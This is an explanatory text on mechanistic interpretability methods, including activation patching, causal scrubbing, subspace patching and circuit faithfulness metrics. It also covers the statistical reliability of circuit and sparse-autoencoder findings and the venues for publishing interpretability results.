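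*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves the activations, runs it on a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, and then repeats the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run.

In the Mary sentence, the researcher could change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Suppose this is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one, and 2.5 after the researcher restores one head. The patching score is

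(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75,

so the head recovers 75% of the difference. A head with no effect scores 0, and one that pushes the answer the wrong way scores below 0.

The 75% does not measure the head's share of the work. If two heads both detect the repeated name and either is enough on its own, restoring either one recovers 100%, so their scores add up to 200%. Disrupting either one on the clean prompt does nothing, because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting one ruins the answer. Patching in both directions helps distinguish these cases.

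### How the set-up changes the answer

The same head can get a different score if the researcher measures probabilities instead of logit differences. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, logit differences of 4, −2 and 2.5 would give "Mary" probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92%. The head would then recover 93% of the difference rather than 75%.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss a component. To look for the two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name, Zhang and Nanda restored each head in turn and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. On the corrupted prompts, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Detection required a fall of 2.7 points, and one of the two heads produced a fall of only 2.2. The logit difference can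 keep falling when the probability is near zero, and it detected both heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend it for that reason, and because it doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally.

How researchers corrupt a prompt also affects the result. Some add random noise to the numbers that represent a word, instead of swapping the word for another. Under noise, a head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appeared to do harm. Noise also disrupted the heads that copy names, which put 58% of their attention on the correct name in normal sentences but 26% and 21% on the two names under noise. When the names were swapped instead, these heads worked as usual, with the names' roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping, which gives the model a prompt it could plausibly encounter. In a separate test of where GPT-2 XL processes facts, noise produced peaks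 two to five times as high as swapping did.

The word a researcher changes in the prompt affects which heads they find. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the three copying heads, but when they changed "Mary" and the first "John" to random names, they found all three with almost every method. This makes sense because the second "John" determines which name the model should pick, while the other two words supply the names it copies. Every head they detected by changing the second "John" was already in the published circuit, but each search missed some of the circuit's heads, so a high score was much more informative than a low one. Lan and colleagues recommend using several sets of prompts and tracking how the results vary.

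Ablation raises a similar question about what should replace the missing activation. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the activations' usual average. They instead used average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Every Mary sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over Mary sentences would have preserved the information they wanted to remove.

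*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, also argues against replacing activations with their average, partly because doing so can put the model in an unnatural state. If a head outputs +1 when the first name is repeated and −1 when the second is, its average is 0, a value the rest of the model never normally receives from it. Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input. This keeps the component's usual range of outputs but removes their connection to the current sentence.

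### Testing a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their 26-head circuit by three criteria. In the formulas below, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced by averages.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, which gives the figure of 87%. The cruder circuit did better, with a gap of only 0.1, probably partly because it left out the two heads that push against the correct name. Redwood Research warns that omitting such opposing parts can make an incomplete explanation look complete.

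**Completeness** requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either is enough to perform the task. An explanation with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If the researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works. So for every set K of heads in the circuit, the difference |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small, where F measures task performance, C is the circuit and M is the full model.

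A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues searched for damaging ones by building up sets one head at a time, each time adding a head that increased the mismatch. The mismatch reached 3.09, which is also 87% of the original 3.56, but here a higher percentage is worse. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team usually could not interpret them. The cruder circuit did about as badly in this search, but it also failed the tests with random sets and whole classes, which the 26-head circuit had passed. The 26-head circuit is therefore still the better explanation.

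**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researcher has to find a set of other heads, K, such that removing the head along with K has a different effect than removing K alone. All 26 heads passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because 1% is small and the researcher chooses K. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal statistical tests to several published circuits and found two that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model.

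### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues added the completeness test largely because other heads had taken over when they removed the three copying heads. They picked out the eight replacements with the largest effects. Four had behaved much like the copying heads all along, while the rest had done other things, such as copying both names equally. The team suspects the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, so the network learns not to depend on any single part.

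*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that such compensation also happens on ordinary text, even when only one head is removed, but that it is imperfect and noisy. Possibly 30% of it comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size. If removing a head makes the activations smaller, LayerNorm enlarges the contributions of all the other heads, so this part of the compensation doesn't need backup heads.

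A small effect after ablation may therefore mean that the component does nothing or that others have replaced it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring the component's direct effect on the output, which is how Wang and colleagues first found the copying heads. They can also check whether other heads contribute more after the removal than before.

### Causal scrubbing

The circuit criteria test whether an explanation names the right parts, but not whether each part does the job the researcher says it does. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test both together. Its example is a small network that receives three numbers and predicts whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. The test goes as follows:

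1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input that should give A the same result. The input (8, 0, 4) will do, because its first number is also above 3. Replace the activations of B and D in the same way, choosing a separate input for each.
3. Replace C's activation with its activation on a random input.
4. Work backwards through the network, making every other replacement that the hypothesis allows.
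5. Run the network with all the replacements in place, repeat this for many inputs, and compare its performance with the original's.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should matter.

Redwood Research applied the method to induction heads. If "Dursley" appears early in a text, these heads help the model complete a later "Durs" with "ley". On the standard account, a head in an earlier layer records which token came before each position. The induction head then finds the position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

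*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of these heads on a two-layer model. Giving the induction heads unrelated text raised the model's prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213, and the standard account recovered only 35% of that difference. Its three claims each recovered more when tested separately. The claim about what the heads copy recovered 90%, the one about what they match against 79%, and the one about what they search for 51%.

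The team then revised the hypothesis. Letting the induction heads use more information from the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting them match on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving several first-layer heads untouched gave 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific about how the model works. A more specific final version scored 86%. Because the team used the score to guide these revisions, a strict test of the final version would need new text.

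A high score is only impressive if the hypothesis is specific. A hypothesis that everything matters allows no replacements, so it automatically scores 100%. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. Its percentages are hard to interpret too. For a model that checks whether brackets balance, the most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of performance, yet the altered model's error was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 it would have got by always giving the same probability. A few months later, a member of the team said they didn't know what such percentages mean.

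The method could also require a lot of computation. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, and a single run of the bracket test combined up to 51 inputs. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later called causal scrubbing "moderately annoying" to implement and thought researchers had little incentive to use a method that made their explanations look bad. In Shlegeris's view, the explanations really were unimpressive, and the results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability within months. But one commenter wrote a separate implementation and found that a published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up quite well.

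### Patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch one direction in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can mislead. For an input x, the network's three hidden units are h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect it but is always 0.

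Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the two units that play no part. Patching along v from another input x′, with hidden units h′, gives

h patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

Here v·h = x/√2 and v·h′ = x′/√2, so

h patched = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the new output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, for example, the patch changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5.

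The patch opens a route that the network never uses on any input. It takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and feeds it into h₂, while h₃, which normally carries the signal, stays at 1. The patch's apparently perfect success therefore does not show that v stores the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction to change which name the model picks, using a block of neurons that had no significant role in Wang and colleagues' account. On sentences with new names and templates, patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. Patching the whole block increased the logit difference by 8%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

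A direction trained in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the other name on average. Removing the part of the direction that the copying heads cannot pick up gave a reduction of 127.5%, and patching the whole residual stream at that point gave 123.6%. So the problem does not affect every patch along a direction, and researchers can check for it.

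### The reply and what remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to the word "illusion". They argue that the check would also reject good explanations. In the tiny network, h₃ is the obvious place to find the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching with that part alone keeps only 20% of the effect.

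The 20% in this argument depends on leaving the shortened vector as it is, whereas patching along a direction normally requires scaling it back to length 1. With rescaling, h₃ keeps 100% of its effect, but so does the misleading direction v, because the tiny network has only one direction that affects the output. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make matters worse for h₃, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. With or without rescaling, the check can't identify the misleading direction in this example, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

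Wu and colleagues point out that the trained direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They had seen about 85% in a study of another model, and regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components share this function, so a component is important if intervening on it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if that intervention alone rarely changes the answer.

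The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues note that the tiny network can be described as computing x − x + x, where two of the terms cancel. On that view, the patch reveals a real signal that is normally cancelled. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the tiny network depend on the choice of coordinates. But they expect to find these directions in every block of neurons between two communicating components, and they think real models are unlikely to contain such cancelling pairs in all of those blocks.

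How much this dispute matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control the output can use the direction, however it produces its effect. If the claim is about how GPT-2 normally picks a name, the result for the whole block is strong evidence that the direction isn't involved, unless the block contains two signals that cancel each other out.

### Maps that can fit any network

Causal abstraction is a general framework for tests like these. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as a theoretical foundation for the field. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and a map that matches its variables to the network's activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

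Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations, and the later layers must be able to produce every output. A flexible enough map can then itself recover the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm, and choose new activations that produce the desired answer.

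This also happened in practice. On the Mary task, Sutter and colleagues trained maps that perfectly matched the algorithm to language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but a linear map misses any information that a model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. They found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity a map needs may be informative. At a minimum, researchers should report what kind of map they used and try the same kind on a random network.

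### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This component is worth studying | One patching run | The run can miss other important components |
| The model uses this information | Patching with two kinds of corrupted prompt, in both directions | Other components can compensate |
| This direction carries the information | Patching the direction, the part of it that can affect the output, and the whole component | The direction may work through a route the model doesn't normally use |
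| These components produce the behaviour | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Nobody can test every set of components |
| Each component does the stated job | Causal scrubbing, or a prediction specific to that job | Two properties that always occur together look the same |

Claims that a mechanism is general require the same tests on other kinds of input and other models.

A quick patching experiment is enough to decide where to look next. Testing 144 heads on 500 sentences takes 72,000 patched forward passes, which one graphics processor can finish in minutes for a model the size of GPT-2 small. The experiment is also enough to support a published claim that goes no further than the measurement, such as "restoring this head recovers 75% of the logit difference on these prompts". It can't show that the remaining heads don't matter, because compensation or a poorly chosen corrupted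 prompt can hide important ones.

If a researcher has only one more day, trying a second kind of corrupted prompt is a better use of it than causal scrubbing. It needs almost no new code, and on the Mary task it revealed all three copying heads, most of which the first kind had missed.

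## Measuring uncertainty and sensitivity to analysis choices

Researchers often report a patching score or a faithfulness percentage as a single number, such as the 87% for the Mary circuit. That number would change somewhat with other sentences from the same template, and perhaps a lot with another reasonable way of ablating and scoring. An SAE feature might not appear at all if the SAE were trained with another random seed. Standard statistics can account for the choice of sentences and the number of heads tested. Measuring the effect of the seed and the method takes extra runs, which researchers often skip.

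### Testing 144 heads at once

When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at that level and no head matters, about seven will still look significant (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.9%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each head then needs a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00035, the second with twice that, and so on. Every head up to the last one that passes is kept, and on average at most 5% of the heads kept will be false positives. This is good enough for deciding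 which heads to study next, but a published claim about one head picked from 144 needs the Bonferroni correction.

Corrections also make tests miss real effects. If a head's true effect is three times the typical sampling error, an uncorrected test will detect it about 85% of the time, but a Bonferroni-corrected test only about 28%. Running 2.4 times as many sentences brings the corrected test back to 85%, which is easy when a template produces the sentences.

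Test sentences are easy to produce in large numbers, which creates the opposite problem too. Almost every head in a trained network probably has some tiny effect on the output, so with enough sentences all 144 will be statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. The size of the effect is therefore more informative than its significance.

### New prompts, different circuits

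Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of a single connection varies from prompt to prompt. When they patched each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the average effect. When they used a fast, widely used approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

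The average can still be estimated well. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 prompts give a typical error of 5%. But to turn the averages into a circuit, software ranks thousands of connections and keeps those above a cut-off, so small errors determine which borderline connections are included.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to test how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts used to find it. They drew a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit again. They did this 100 times and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that score, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 72.

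Changing the search method could reduce the overlap much further. In one task, a Llama model has to name a year later than a given one. The team ran seven versions of the search, and one of the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.09 with the most typical one, although the outputs of both differed from the full model's on only about 20% of inputs. The lowest overlap on the Mary task was 0.07, but those circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs. The year task is the better evidence, because there is no reason to expect circuits that fail to reproduce a behaviour to resemble each other.

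### Same data, different seed

SAE training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only those starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another, and counted a feature as shared only if the encoder and the decoder gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

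Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description could tell with 87% accuracy which passages activated it. Its assigned counterpart in the second SAE was unrelated. Failing to find a feature in one SAE therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it. However, features that turned up under more seeds had better interpretability scores on average.

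The 30% figure depends on the setup. Overlap rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for SAEs of an older design. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for smaller SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up a model's activations, but that nobody should treat it as the full list of features the model uses. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another team had matched features between those SAEs across neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared seed.

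### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same Mary circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by replacing whole heads outside the circuit with averages at particular positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, rather than an average, lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The seven earlier papers they reviewed had each used a different combination.

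A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's score gap between the two names is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. The circuit's average gap is 2 and the model's is 2.25, which gives a faithfulness of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. The circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few sentences, presumably because the model's own gap was close to zero.

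Miller and colleagues don't think any single one of these tests is right, because they measure different things. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. In a tiny model whose circuit was known in advance, three automated search methods seemed to miss the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it with the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

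Another approach is to replace the single score with formal tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies three strict ones to six circuits:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

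Two circuits that researchers built into a model by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated patterns passed the last two, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The Mary circuit and a circuit for the year task failed all three. The year circuit could lose about half its connections without becoming less faithful.

These results should be interpreted carefully because a circuit passes unless the data provide evidence against it. In the first two tests, a small sample makes passing easier, and the team didn't measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The Bonferroni correction also makes the minimality test easier to pass, because it requires stronger evidence to call a connection unnecessary. A fail is therefore more informative than a pass, but a circuit that fails can still be good. In an easier test, the Mary circuit matched the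 model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

### Fifteen thousand ways to analyse one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) measures what happens when many analysis choices vary together. The paper is motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

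The study used GPT-2 small on the Mary task and varied seven analysis choices: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the kind of corrupted prompt, the metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt variant and the seed that picked the prompts. Every option came from published software. The preregistered plan covered all 18,480 combinations and included an abstract drafted for either outcome. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of those, no circuit satisfied the rule for choosing a size, leaving 7,561.

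A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late) and how widely it was spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, to a small circuit in the late layers.

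If all analysts agreed in advance on the metric, 59.4% of pairs would still differ, and agreeing on any other single choice would leave more than 70% differing. The seed made almost no difference. A researcher who reran one analysis on fresh prompts would have seen little of this disagreement.

Much of the 73.2% comes from differences in circuit size, though. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and whether a statement calls a circuit "sparse" or "distributed" mostly depends on how many connections the analyst kept. Among circuits of the same size, only 27.5% of pairs differed, averaged across sizes. Between 34% and 58% of pairs differed at each size below 5,000 connections, while circuits with 5,000 or more all led to the same statement.

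Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. At fixed size, the real circuits were more consistent, giving different statements on 27.5% of pairs against 42.3% for random circuits. Over the whole grid, random circuits of matching sizes looked more consistent than the real ones, with 67.7% of pairs differing, but only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model, so the program always describes it in the same way. The searches therefore produce more agreement than chance, though not enough for the study's legal purpose, which required at least 80% of analyses to agree.

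Another reason to discount the headline figure is that a third of the usable analyses ended with a circuit of only 10 connections. Circuits that small gave the right name about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and few researchers would publish a circuit that can't do the task. Many of these small circuits got through because nearly every circuit passed one metric, which scores the damage from removing a circuit. That metric was used in 52% of the usable analyses instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one model and one task, and its preregistered repeat on Pythia 160M had not yet run when the paper came out.

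### Explanations that pass the same test

Some disagreement would remain even with unlimited prompts and perfect measurements. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if no amount of the available kind of data can determine it. Similarly, an explanation is non-identifiable if an incompatible explanation passes the same tests equally well.

The "exclusive or" function, XOR, is a small example. It takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

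| a | b | a or b | a and b | a but not b | b but not a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One network could compute XOR by computing "a or b" and "a and b", and outputting 1 when the first holds and the second doesn't. Another could compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", and output 1 when either holds. Both give the correct output on all four possible inputs, so comparing their outputs can't show which method a network uses.

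Examining a network's internals does not always identify a single explanation of its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. They proposed two algorithms for XOR and, for each one, found several places in the network where changing an activation had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. When they started from circuits instead, they found many small ones that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit.

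More data reduces sampling error but can't help choose between the rival explanations, because they agree on all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests either allowing fewer kinds of explanation or running more targeted interventions for which those explanations predict different results. Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up on uniqueness and accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for fixing a known fault but riskier for predicting what a model will do in untested situations, where explanations that agree on every test can make different predictions.

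### Different circuits, one computation

Two circuits can also look different without being rival explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some filler, then A B C, and should continue with D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture, and searched for a circuit three times for each model in each condition. This produced 75 circuits.

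Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly but significantly more than circuits from different bands, which suggested some specialisation in rare or common words. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so repeating the search on the same kind of words changed the circuit nearly as much as switching to a different kind did.

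Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences did. They took the connections common to all conditions, added those that appeared in only one band, and measured the improvement on every band. The added connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found the difference.

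This was visible only under a strict evaluation that kept just the selected connections. When the team also kept every other connection leaving the same heads, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points and almost any circuit looked good. The main test could miss a real advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

*Explanation Multiplicity* responds to this objection by arguing that if its circuits all did the same thing, they should be right and wrong on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits agreed on only 60% of sentences, barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance. This evidence is weaker than it looks because so many of the circuits performed close to chance. The best ones were about 95% accurate, and two such circuits would agree on 90.5% of sentences even if their errors were unrelated. Two circuits could also work in the same way and still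 get different borderline sentences wrong.

The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues used one search method and, in all but the smallest model, circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. One careful method may well keep finding versions of the same mechanism, while a range of methods and thresholds produces some circuits that describe it and many that don't. Either way, low overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, and one search isn't enough to claim that the exact connections it found are the mechanism. Connections that appear in most repeats are a safer basis for a claim.

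### Error bars on the wrong measure

The checks so far are useful only if the number is worth measuring. Olah and Jermyn criticise papers that invent a metric and measure it carefully without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. They call this a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science", after Richard Feynman's essay on research that imitates the outward form of science. They also recall Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same averages, spreads and correlation but look very different when plotted.

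Their example comes from their own team. SAE training usually includes a penalty that grows in proportion to how strongly features activate, which keeps the number of active features small. In February 2024, Jermyn and three colleagues at Anthropic described an alternative penalty on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team's online journal. It used the tanh function, which levels off, so it penalised a strongly active feature little more than a moderately active one. The summary statistics looked very promising. The team realised that the statistics were misleading only later, when people inspected the features themselves. Running more seeds would have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading improvement.

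Chanin's audit of SAEBench shows that this can happen to a field's standard benchmark. One SAEBench metric is computed by removing the SAE features most relevant to one concept, such as a profession, and testing whether this degrades a probe for that concept more than probes for similar concepts. When Chanin scored one SAE five times with different seeds, removing 500 features each time, the results varied by only about 3%. Yet the score fell as SAEs received more training, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one.

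A second metric tests whether removing features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading association, such as the assumption that all doctors are men. Chanin checked it on artificial data with known features, so that a perfect SAE could be constructed. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In a version of the metric that removes more features, better SAEs tended to score worse.

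The more valid metrics often weren't precise enough for the comparisons they're used for. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On about ten of the benchmark's 34 scores, the best variant was different for each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed. The most reliable metric averages over 113 datasets, while the older version of the same test uses five. The tests of ranking and training covered only one language model, and the artificial data may not resemble real activations closely enough.

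Olah and Jermyn found their problem by looking at features, and Chanin found these faults by running more statistics on cases where the right answer was known. Either check should come before the error bars, and neither takes long compared with training the SAEs. Reading 50 randomly chosen features from each version takes an afternoon, and a minimal statistical check is whether a fully trained SAE scores better than a barely trained one.

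### What an author can afford to report

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap repeats for every circuit, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. That many repeats is practical with fast approximations but not with slower methods. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their circuit searches, or nearly 10 hours per circuit, so 100 repeats of one search would take about 1,000 hours. They calculated that two to five repeats per condition were enough to detect the differences they were looking for.

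A cheaper minimum is within reach of almost any project:

- The size of the main effect, with the number of prompts and a 95% interval. If the researcher has saved the score for each prompt, calculating the interval takes seconds.
- The number of heads, features or layers tested, and the correction used.
- Three runs with different seeds for anything that involves training, or three searches on fresh prompts for a circuit, with the overlap between them. If an SAE is too expensive to train again, the author can say that the features come from one seed.
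- The result under a second metric and a second kind of ablation or corrupted prompt, whether or not it agrees.
- One reason to believe that the metric measures the right thing, such as a case with a known answer or a reading of random examples.

A claim about a single head can be reported with its uncertainty and its sensitivity to analysis choices in a few sentences: "Restoring this head recovered 31% of the logit difference on 500 new sentences (95% interval: 30% to 32%). We tested all 144 heads, and the effect passes a Bonferroni correction. With a second kind of corrupted prompt, the head recovered 22%." In this invented example, the interval is only two points wide, but changing the kind of corrupted prompt lowers the result by nine points. A reader who saw only the first sentence would think the 31% was far more certain than it is.

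## Choosing where to publish and how to label a result

After measuring a result, a researcher must decide where to publish it and how strongly to word it. Interpretability researchers have more publishing options than most scientists because much of their field developed on websites. One option is arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The delays in the table are typical, but individual cases vary a lot.

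| Route | Who checks it first | Delay | What it can contain | How authors correct it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Nobody, or the author's friends | Hours | Anything, including failures and half-finished work | They edit the post | Votes, comments and a reputation on the forum |
| Laboratory update | Colleagues | Weeks | Short notes, negative results, interactive figures | A notice on the old note, or a new note | Named authors, some citations |
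| Laboratory-hosted paper | Colleagues and invited outsiders | Weeks to months | Long articles with interactive figures | They edit the page or add comments | Citations, helped by the laboratory's name |
| arXiv preprint | Moderators, who check topic and format but not results | Days | Static papers of any length | A new version, with the old ones still available | Citations |
| Workshop paper | Usually two or three reviewers | One to three months | Short papers, including early results | Usually a new preprint version | A line on a CV, and often the option of a later conference paper |
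| Peer-reviewed conference or journal | Usually three or more reviewers and an editor | Four months to over a year | Static papers, usually with a page limit | A formal correction or retraction | The most weight in academic hiring |

Many results take more than one route. Nanda's work on Othello-GPT, for example, was a forum post months before it was a paper.

### How the field came to publish online

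*Zoom In* appeared in Distill, an online journal that launched in March 2017. In the launch announcement, Nielsen (2017) complained that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s. The new journal would publish articles that combined explanation, code, data and interactive graphics. Distill (2018) reported that by August 2018 the journal had reached more than a million people and its articles averaged 23 citations each. The editors admitted that comparing this average with those of other journals was somewhat unfair, because Distill published so few articles.

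Distill's founders thought that institutions undervalued good explanations and visualisations because they didn't regard them as real publications, and that a journal would let authors earn academic credit for them. In Distill (2021), the editors announced that they no longer believed a journal would make this difference and were putting Distill on hiatus. They thought that open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, that conservative ones had not changed their minds, and that the main obstacle for authors was the amount of work. The editors, all volunteers, had spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, and several burned out. They also found it hard to coach an author for weeks and then decide whether to reject the article.

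The editors expected most researchers to end up publishing their own work. They accepted that peer review can filter out bad papers, give junior researchers feedback and, when it hides names, make decisions fairer. But they doubted that it catches many errors, and noted that most papers interest only a handful of people. After experimenting with published discussions, they reported that reviewers would work far harder when a paper mattered to the field and their comments counted as a contribution. They based these judgements on running one small journal, and gave no data on how many errors reviewers catch.

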